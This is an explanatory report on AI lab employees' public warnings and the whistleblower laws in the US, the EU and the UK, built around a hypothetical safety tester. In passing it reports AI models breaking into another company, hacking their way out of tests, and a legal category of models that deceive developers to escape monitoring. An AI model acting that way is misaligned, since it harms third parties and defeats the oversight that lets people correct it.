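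Organisers can get more people to sign a letter without changing anyone's mind about AI. They can collect names privately and publish only when there are many, recruit senior people first, or let nervous people sign anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* used all three methods, at least in part. About 86% of the names Willison counted were there on the day of publication, so most signers probably joined before the public saw the letter. If people signed because others had, this mostly happened inside the companies.

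Two signers hoped the letter would make other people more willing to speak up. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that people at all the labs, in China as well as the US, can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down.

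Signatures rose from 13 on the 2024 open letter to more than 1,100 in 2026, which doesn't prove that opinion inside the labs changed as much. Opinion surely did change somewhat, since models had become far more capable and one had just broken into another company. But signing also became safer, and the 2026 signers addressed their request to the government, while the 2024 signers wanted their own employers to give up power over critics.

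The reach of a warning is just as hard to interpret. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation post in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive, and cites work by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how a claim can seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Repetition can have this effect whether a claim is true or false, so Coxon's larger audience does not make him more likely to be right than Leike.

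### Do labs tolerate general warnings more than specific ones?

The evidence so far fits the hypothesis that lab employees can safely say AI might kill everyone, but not that their own company botched a launch. Judith could have signed the July letter under her own name, and so could the director who stopped her biology test, because nothing in the letter was about him.

The signers could write what they liked in the 70 comments, but none criticised a particular decision by their own employer. The closest was Swante Scholz of Google, who worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Only Walker Smith of Meta mentioned the Hugging Face attack, which involved OpenAI's models, calling it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". The five anonymous commenters were no more specific than the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because people commenting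 on a general letter will mostly write general comments.

One counterexample is a letter that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed in February 2026, urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so the signers were trying to influence a specific deal. Google still signed a classified agreement that April.

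Individual employees have also spoken up in public. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in autumn 2025, Boaz Barak, a researcher there, wrote that it was too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the pitfalls of social media and deepfakes. That October, Encode revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed it for private messages about AI legislation. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, posted that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Kwon replied that OpenAI had legitimate questions about Encode's support for Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Barak and Achiam still worked at OpenAI when they signed the July letter nine months later.

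General subjects are not always safe either. Google wanted Gebru's paper withdrawn even though it was about language models in general, and OpenAI was reportedly reluctant to publish on job losses, which are also a general topic.

These cases are more consistent with a narrower version of the hypothesis, that current employees almost never reveal under their own names a damaging fact the company has kept to itself. Barak, Achiam and the February signers all relied on facts that were already public, and so did Marks when he mentioned AI systems hacking their way out of tests. The closest parallel to Judith's story, an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, relied on unnamed sources. When Obsolete asked about it, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still very rigorous and suggested that talk of reduced testing was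 not "very fair".

Confidentiality agreements explain much of this pattern, even if labs are not especially hostile to specific criticism. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare general warnings with specific criticism based only on public facts, from employees of similar seniority, and there are too few public cases to do that well. Barak and Achiam were also senior and fairly gentle, and a junior engineer who wrote the same thing more angrily might have fared worse.

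Counting punishments would be a misleading way to judge which statements are risky. Suppose a lab punishes one in 100 employees who give a general warning and one in five who criticise a specific decision. If 500 people give general warnings and only five dare to criticise a specific decision, outsiders will see five punishments for general warnings and one for specific criticism. They might conclude that general warnings are more dangerous, when specific criticism is 20 times as likely to lead to punishment.

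### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think labs tolerate talk of extinction because it makes their products sound extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. In 2021, the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch as true. When thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development in 2023, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two of their coauthors on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper replied that the letter fed the hype and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

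Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," anticipating that accusation. Giving up his equity makes him more credible than a colleague who still holds shares, although he could have gained in other ways, such as fame. An anonymous Anthropic employee similarly complained under the July letter that people outside the labs think the capabilities "might be marketing" while staff are debating whether AI will advance past their control in two years or four.

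The warnings also had consequences that no marketing department would want. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. It would also be odd to market a company by telling the public, as Hubinger did while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, that it has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build.

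A milder version of the criticism could still be true. Hubinger can be sincere while his employer benefits from looking honest and from seeming to own something powerful. If the marketing argument is right, labs will also tolerate general warnings and resist specific ones, since telling customers that a director cut a model's biology test short doesn't help sell the model. But a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would behave the same way, so we can't infer the motive from this pattern.

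A better test is how a lab responds when warnings start to cost it money. If Anthropic had valued its staff's warnings only as advertising, it would have had good reason to keep staff quiet in the ten weeks between Coxon's resignation and its stock market debut. It is not known to have tried, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the warnings raised or lowered the share price.

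## Which warnings does the law protect today?

The law protects employees from retaliation for certain reports, known as protected disclosures, but gives them no general right to warn people about AI. Whether a report is protected depends on what it is about, who receives it and what the employee reasonably believed. In the United States, the report usually has to go to the employer or a government body. European and British law can also protect employees who go to the press, but under stricter conditions.

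Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, so lab employees in the US rely on older federal rules and on state law. A general explanation of these rules cannot replace legal advice, because a small difference in the facts can change whether the law protects a warning.

### What federal law covers

SEC Rule 21F-17, the rule at issue in the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts, forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly" with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement over such communication breaks the rule. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, notes that the wording could apply to anyone. The SEC has used the rule against privately held companies, including Monolith Resources, an energy company it fined in 2023 for separation agreements that made departing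 staff give up whistleblower awards. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* dates active enforcement against terms in separation agreements to 2015.

When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2011) noted that the Dodd-Frank Act also bans retaliation against people who give the agency information. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that this ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't cover an employee who tells only her boss. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports of fraud at listed companies, and Anthropic has been one since November 2026.

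A shortened biology test is not a securities violation by itself, but it could become part of one if Judith's lab raised money from investors who relied on a misleading safety report. She would need some reason to think that had happened.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers employees whose evidence of wrongdoing may contain a trade secret. They are immune from federal and state trade-secret claims if they give the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't recover extra damages and legal fees if they later sue an employee who wasn't told. So Judith may find a paragraph about it in her NDA.

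The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or third-party evaluators, or disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. It also does not address breach-of-contract claims, although American courts are often reluctant to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime or a regulatory violation to the authorities.

Federal labour law limits some of the contracts that employees sign when they leave their jobs. It protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law merely by offering laid-off workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement clauses. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing the board's wider reasoning. The board's general counsel withdrew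 the guidance on the ruling in 2025, and a board with different members could overrule the ruling itself. Anyone offered such an agreement would need to check whether the ruling still stands.

This law does not cover supervisors, managers or independent contractors. A senior researcher who can hire, discipline or direct other staff may therefore have no protection, even though she probably knows more about the lab's risks than the people she supervises. Protection also depends on whether the concern is about working conditions. Complaining with colleagues that rushed launches mean 80-hour weeks clearly is, but warning that a model could help someone build a weapon probably isn't.

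### Whom California's SB 53 covers

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. They can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. Employers may not adopt rules that prevent such reports. In 2023, the state's supreme court held that a report counts even if the person who receives it already knows about the problem. This would help Judith, whose director knows that he stopped the test.

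Before 2026, section 1102.5 left many warnings about AI unprotected. Hardly any law governed how labs tested their models, so an employee who saw dangerous carelessness usually had no violation to report.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, narrowed this gap when it took effect on January 1, 2026. It created new duties for labs, so employees can report labs that violate them. It also protects some employees who report a danger even when no one has broken a law.

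The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

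SB 53's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Judith clearly qualifies because she tests models for dangerous capabilities. An engineer who trains those models might not, and a salesperson who saw the director's message almost certainly would not. The definition also leaves out contractors.

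Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees who are not eligible, such as the salesperson, still have the right to report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. She could tell the state that the lab's safety report was misleading. She would lose protection only if she reported a danger that involved no violation.

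### How bad does the danger have to be?

A covered employee who reports a danger under SB 53 needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the lab's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

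The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form and harm from lawful federal government activity.

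These thresholds exclude many concerns that lab employees have raised. Ryan Beiermeister's objection to sexual content in ChatGPT would not qualify, because any harm to teenagers would be spread over many separate cases and involve none of the three behaviours. A warning about job losses would not qualify either. A future attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the second behaviour, but an employee would still have to connect it to a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

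Judith's worry is about a biological weapon, so it fits the definition much better. The word "specific" is harder for her to satisfy, because the early results showed nothing alarming and the lab never ran the trials that might have. An employee can have good reason to think that nobody knows whether a model is dangerous without having good reason to think that it is. Judith would have a stronger case if she reported a violation. If the lab's published framework promised to complete certain tests, or if the safety report was misleading about them, she wouldn't need to prove that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

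### Who may receive the report, and how

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Labs may not retaliate against her for doing so, or use a contract or policy to stop her. She can also use a state hotline. Her report is exempt from public records requests, though officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor or other agencies.

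The list does not include the press, the public or third-party evaluators. If Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang sued OpenAI under SB 53 for firing them, the law would not protect anything they shared with METR or posted on X. It could protect warnings they gave their managers, so their case would depend heavily on what they had said inside the company, most of which is not public.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The update requirement is stricter than the published policies at OpenAI and Anthropic, which set no deadline for answering a safety concern. However, the law covers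 only reports of catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53.

An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore be entitled to make a report but not be protected from retaliation if someone identifies her.

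Labs must tell covered employees about these rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but counts the secure channel and the notices among its strengths.

### What an employee has to prove

In the earlier example, Judith lost her job after emailing METR against company rules and then complaining to her board, though three colleagues had received only a reminder for similar emails. Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her complaint was a contributing factor in the firing, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The complaint need not have been the main factor.

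The lab would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never complained. If the judge thought there was a 65% chance of that, the lab would lose, because California courts describe this standard as requiring a high probability. The same 65% would be enough under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only more than 50%. The three colleagues who kept their jobs would make the lab's case harder to prove. Section 1102.5 claims follow the same two steps.

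SB 53 lets a court order a lab to stop or undo retaliation while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The judge has to consider the chilling effect on other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins her case can also recover her lawyer's fees. The lab may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation, although an employee can add claims under other state laws. Its fines apply when a large developer publishes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of what investors thought OpenAI was worth in 2026.

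It is unclear whether any employee has sued under SB 53 yet. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes accusations of deceptive safety claims. A suit over the treatment of the public would not show whether the protections for employees work. The attorney general must start publishing annual, anonymised information about employee reports in 2027, so there are no official figures yet.

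### New York protects more people than its AI law suggests

The RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, contains no whistleblower protections. Legislators removed them from an earlier version of the bill. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Employees in New York can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which the legislature broadened in 2021, effective January 2022. It protects current and former employees, and some independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve 50 casualties, and the person reporting it doesn't have to work in risk management, so an engineer, a salesperson or someone who resigned last month could qualify.

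Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to journalists or METR. An employee usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, for example if she reasonably fears that someone will destroy evidence or that the danger is imminent. California has no such requirement. An employee who wins under Section 740 can get back her job and lost pay, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously or wilfully.

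Once the RAISE Act takes effect, it will also give New York employees new violations to report under section 740, as SB 53 did for employees in California.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who have left. A report can concern a reasonable suspicion, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it.

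Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied this directive to breaches of its own rules. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the changes, shows this date unchanged. Formal enforcement of the duties on companies that make general-purpose models began the same day, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so an employee who reports a problem with an older model may find that it isn't yet a breach.

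The AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable models, assess and reduce their serious risks, and keep them secure. Cutting a biology test short could breach these duties, depending on what other evidence the company had. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for people in AI, say it is unclear whether the law protects reports about risks that arise only when a company uses a model internally. This uncertainty matters because labs use their strongest models themselves before anyone outside can.

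Suppose Judith's lab has an office in Paris, and a colleague there saw the same message from the director. He can report it internally or go straight to the authorities. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. If the company punishes him after he reports, the law presumes retaliation, and the company must prove it had good grounds. Retaliation includes blacklisting someone across an industry, which is a real worry in a field as small as AI safety.

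The directive also gives broader protection for the use of evidence. If the colleague reasonably believes that disclosing a trade secret or confidential document is necessary to reveal the breach, he is not liable for disclosing it. He is not liable for having obtained it either, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. No contract, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration, can waive these rights. The directive does not cover classified information, and someone who knowingly reports something false can face penalties.

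An employee can go to a newspaper after reporting to the authorities if nobody took appropriate action in time, usually three months, which is a long time when the model is already on sale. The employee can go sooner with reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

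Each member state has to write the directive into national law. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 European Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' laws, both in what they covered and in how they protected people from retaliation. They also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act, so the colleague would need to check current French law.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

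The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the office's online channel for people with a professional connection to such a company. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, even when answering the office's questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to respond within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

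The office runs a separate tool for complaints from anyone else, and the two tools' names are easy to confuse. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* says that complainants have to identify themselves, so an insider who picks the wrong form would give up her anonymity.

An employee in California can apparently use the whistleblower tool too, because it requires a professional connection to the company but not residence in Europe. But the directive protects people from retaliation only if EU law governs their working relationship. If Judith sent her report from San Francisco under an ordinary US contract, the AI Office could investigate her lab but could do little to protect her job, so she would have to rely mainly on anonymity.

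### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU before member states had to adopt the directive, and it relies on its own Employment Rights Act 1996. The act protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to "the health or safety of any individual", and the deliberate concealment of either. The danger can be past, present or likely, and it doesn't have to involve breaking a law.

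That is much broader than SB 53, because it sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't require the employee to work on risk. But the word "likely" may exclude some warnings about AI. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), which concerned a likely breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If a tribunal read it the same way for danger, a researcher who thought a model had a 2% chance of helping to kill thousands of people would not qualify on that ground, even if her estimate was reasonable.

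She might instead qualify by reporting a legal breach. Under the act, it doesn't matter where the breach happened or which country's law applies to it. A researcher in London could therefore report a breach of California's ban on misleading safety statements or of the EU's AI Act.

Section 43J of the act makes any contract term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This applies to NDAs, settlements and the nondisparagement clause in some Google DeepMind contracts. But the rest of the clause remains in force. If an employee says that Google's leaders have poor judgement, she is giving an opinion, which usually doesn't disclose the kind of information the act protects. If she tells a newspaper about a real danger, the clause is void only if she also meets the act's conditions for going to the press.

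If an employer dismisses an employee mainly for making a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, no matter how briefly she has worked there. The tribunal can award compensation without the usual limit. It can also order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing if she applies within seven days of being dismissed and seems likely to win.

The word "mainly" makes the mixed case harder to win than in California. If a tribunal decided that Judith's email to METR mattered more to the lab than her complaint, she would lose her whistleblowing claim over the dismissal, even though the complaint had contributed to it. She had worked there for two and a half years, so she could still argue that firing her was unfair because three colleagues had received only a reminder. Under California's at-will rule, she would have no comparable claim.

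British law also addresses the cat's paw problem. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented poor performance to get rid of an employee who had reported wrongdoing, and another manager believed the claim and dismissed her in good faith. The UK Supreme Court held that the real reason for the dismissal was the hidden one, her report of wrongdoing.

### Judith's four routes in San Francisco and London

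Suppose Judith could work for her lab in San Francisco under a Californian contract or in its London office under a British one. In either case, she has the director's message and the published safety report, and she thinks the report misled the public.

| Whom she tells | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected if she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation or a catastrophic danger | Protected if she reasonably believes the information shows a breach or danger and is in the public interest |
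| A regulator | Protected on the same test, for the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if the body is on an official list, covers the subject, and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true |
| A third-party evaluator | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected like a report to her employer if the lab authorised the procedure; otherwise as for a journalist |
| A journalist | Generally not protected | Protected only on strict further conditions |

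How an employee words a complaint to her manager could decide whether the law protects it. "I think we should have finished the test" sounds like a professional disagreement, and a lab could argue that she never suggested anything unlawful. If she writes that the director stopped the test on day four and that the safety report may therefore mislead the public, she has disclosed a fact and connected it to a legal duty. If she is later fired, the date on a written complaint would also help her show that she complained first.

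In San Francisco, a regulator is probably her safest recipient outside the company. She can go to the attorney general without telling her manager first. The trade-secret immunity would cover confidential technical details she gave the office to report a suspected violation. But SB 53 doesn't give her general permission to copy files, so she should ask a lawyer before she takes any. The law in both cities protects conversations with a lawyer about a suspected violation.

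Reporting is more awkward in London because Britain has no general AI regulator. The official list of recipients, called prescribed persons, is organised by subject. The Health and Safety Executive deals with danger to the public from work activities, but it might say that a stranger misusing a model is outside its remit. Members of Parliament are also on the list and can receive reports on any subject that another listed body covers. Writing to the EU's AI Office might be the most useful thing she could do about the model, but the office is not on the British list, so to be protected she would have to meet the same conditions as if she had gone to a journalist.

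Whether Judith can safely talk to METR depends largely on what the lab has allowed. If answering METR's questions about test schedules is part of her job, she does not breach her NDA by doing so. In London, she also benefits because the law treats a disclosure made through an authorised procedure of this kind as one made to her employer. In San Francisco, permission to talk would help her defend herself in a lawsuit over the NDA, but SB 53 would not stop the lab from firing her for what she told METR. If she gave her manager the same information first, that report could be protected, and the lab would have to distinguish it from what she told METR when explaining why it fired her.

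A journalist is the riskiest person to tell in both places. If Judith, in San Francisco, reported to the attorney general and then to a newspaper, only the first report would be protected. The lab could not lawfully fire her for that report, but it could probably easily prove that it would have fired her anyway for going to the newspaper.

In London, she would have a real chance of protection if she had already complained to the lab about substantially the same thing. She must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable. The tribunal would consider how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing, and what the lab had done about her complaint. It could skip some of these questions if the failure was exceptionally serious, but a test that stopped early and found nothing may not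 meet that standard. She would improve her chances by refusing payment and telling the reporter only about day four and the safety report, not the prompts her team used on the model.

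## What would a right to warn add, and what are the objections?

Judith's lab in San Francisco could lawfully fire her for telling METR or a newspaper that a director cut short the biology test. A right to warn would let employees report serious AI risks without retaliation even when nobody has broken a law. Lab employees asked their companies for such a right in 2024, including the freedom to warn the public. The bills in Congress would protect only reports to an employer or the government.

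### What the 2024 letter asked for

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory who gave his name while working at one of the labs. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

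The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked labs to commit to four principles. Saunders, one of the signers, explained how he thought each should work, using an imaginary company, AICorp, and an employee, Eve.

The first principle is that a company will not forbid criticism about risk or punish it by interfering with vested equity. Saunders applies this to opinions and public facts. The principle would end the kind of pressure that Daniel Kokotajlo resisted at OpenAI, but it would not allow anyone to reveal secrets.

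Under the second principle, current and former employees get an anonymous way to send concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with technical expertise. Saunders wants all of them to receive the concern at the same time so the company cannot suppress it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller. He hopes the independent organisation would be credible enough to announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, without giving details.

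The third principle goes much further. Companies would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Staff could then reveal confidential facts that are not trade secrets. He imagines AICorp encouraging staff to post every month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all". It would be an abuse of the arrangement for AICorp to quietly reprimand people who posted bad news, or for Eve to use her post to complain about her manager's personality.

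The fourth principle protects employees who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed. That information can include trade secrets, though the letter says people should avoid revealing anything unnecessarily. In Saunders's example, AICorp has 30 days to answer Eve's concern. When the deadline passes without a reply, she tells a reporter as little as she can. She would not be justified in skipping the process and posting intellectual property in an angry thread.

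Judith could rely on the third principle to tell a newspaper about day four. She would need the fourth principle only if she had to reveal something like the design of the tests to make her point.

### Which labs have adopted any of it

OpenAI told the New York Times in 2024 that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not accept the four principles. No leading lab appears to have adopted all of them.

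Labs have moved furthest on the first. OpenAI made concessions in 2024, and Google made a more limited promise in 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that no nondisparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

The anonymous channels at OpenAI and Anthropic meet only part of the second principle, because neither company automatically sends a copy of each report to an outside organisation. Both companies meet part of the third principle, because they tolerate a good deal of public worry about AI from their staff. No lab is known to let employees publish confidential facts about safety whenever they see fit, or to have accepted the fourth principle.

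A company can also withdraw a promise. Employees would have a more secure right if Congress wrote it into law.

### What Grassley's bill says

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It differs from the letter in almost every respect:

| | The 2024 letter | Grassley's bill |
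|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Current and former employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Any concern about risk | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a serious danger, and weak security |
| Who can receive it | The board, regulators, an independent organisation and the public | Supervisors, colleagues who can act on it, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
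| Remedy for retaliation | None beyond the company's promise | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |
| Contracts | No ban on risk-related criticism | No contract can waive these rights or force a claim into arbitration first |

The bill has no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a small start-up as well as OpenAI. The security provision covers any lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. It would probably have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner for his memo about spies if he gave it to executives who could fix the problem, but the bill would not have protected him for sending a planning document to outside researchers.

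An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but the procedure for her initial complaint comes from an airline whistleblower law, which gives employees only 90 days to file. Someone who relied on the six-year limit might therefore miss the first deadline and lose her claim. The burden of proof also comes from the airline law and has the same two steps as California's.

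### The other proposals, and where they stand

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists an amendment from the two senators on June 24 that the Senate ordered "to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later. The original already covered independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say this version improves on it by adding contractors.

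The Great American AI Act is much broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the act would turn leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. Sayidali and colleagues credit both the draft and Grassley's bill with protecting reports made inside and outside the company, requiring only a reasonable belief, and keeping claims out of forced arbitration.

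The draft would help employees in states with weak laws, but a national standard modelled on California's SB 53 could adopt that law's high threshold for catastrophic harm, which Grassley's bill does not have. The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Depending on how Congress worded that restriction, Californians could gain nothing and employees in New York might lose some protection.

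By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Grassley's bill went to the Senate's labour committee on the day he introduced it, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no further step. The defence amendment does not appear to have received a vote. Many observers thought the Great American AI Act was unlikely even to leave committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

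Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold the Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. The new majorities will not necessarily hurt Grassley's bill, since half its original sponsors were Democrats, but somebody will have to reintroduce it.

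Some lab employees may already have a similar right because their company sells to the Pentagon. Federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though it is less clear whether the danger must be connected to the contract. The Senate voted in 2026 to extend that law from employees to a wider group of "protected individuals", according to the text reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). House leaders put the bill on their calendar for November 30.

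### What counts as a "substantial and specific danger"?

The most important phrase in Grassley's bill comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, courts have never required a catastrophe before such an employee may speak, but they have not protected every sincere worry either.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police. In 2003 she told the Washington Post that her force was too small, and that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The government fired her. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. The court ruled in 2010 that the law protected what Chambers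 had said about the parkway, and she got her job back in 2011, more than six years after losing it.

Chambers could point to a particular road and to accidents that were already happening. In 1999 the same court had refused to protect a prison psychologist who warned about the arrangements for suicidal inmates, because it found the danger too speculative.

Warnings about AI often concern harms that are unlikely but enormous. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths have the same expected toll, but a judge who first asks how likely the harm is may protect only a warning about the second. Judith can't even estimate the probability, because the lab stopped the trials that would have helped her do so.

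Under the bill, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that there was a danger, so she could be wrong and still be protected. If she had watched a model give working instructions for a pathogen, she would have a strong case even if no one had been hurt.

Chambers was talking to a newspaper, which the law for federal employees generally allows if the information isn't classified or barred from release by statute. Grassley's bill copies that law's description of the danger but doesn't give employees the same freedom to speak to the press.

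### The company's response to the danger

The bill also adds a phrase that is not in the older law, so that it protects a report about a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger instead of a report about the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that it would require an employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

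They probably overstate the first problem, since an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. But the wording creates another problem. Suppose Judith discovers a serious danger on Monday, tells her manager on Tuesday, and loses her job on Wednesday. The company has hardly had time to respond, so it could argue that she never reported a failure. The bill would then give the weakest protection to quick internal warnings, which a company should most want to receive.

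The other half of the bill's definition would not help Judith much, because it covers only violations of federal law and her best argument rests on SB 53, a California law. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state AI laws to the definition. Unless that happens, she would have to bring her SB 53 claim under California law.

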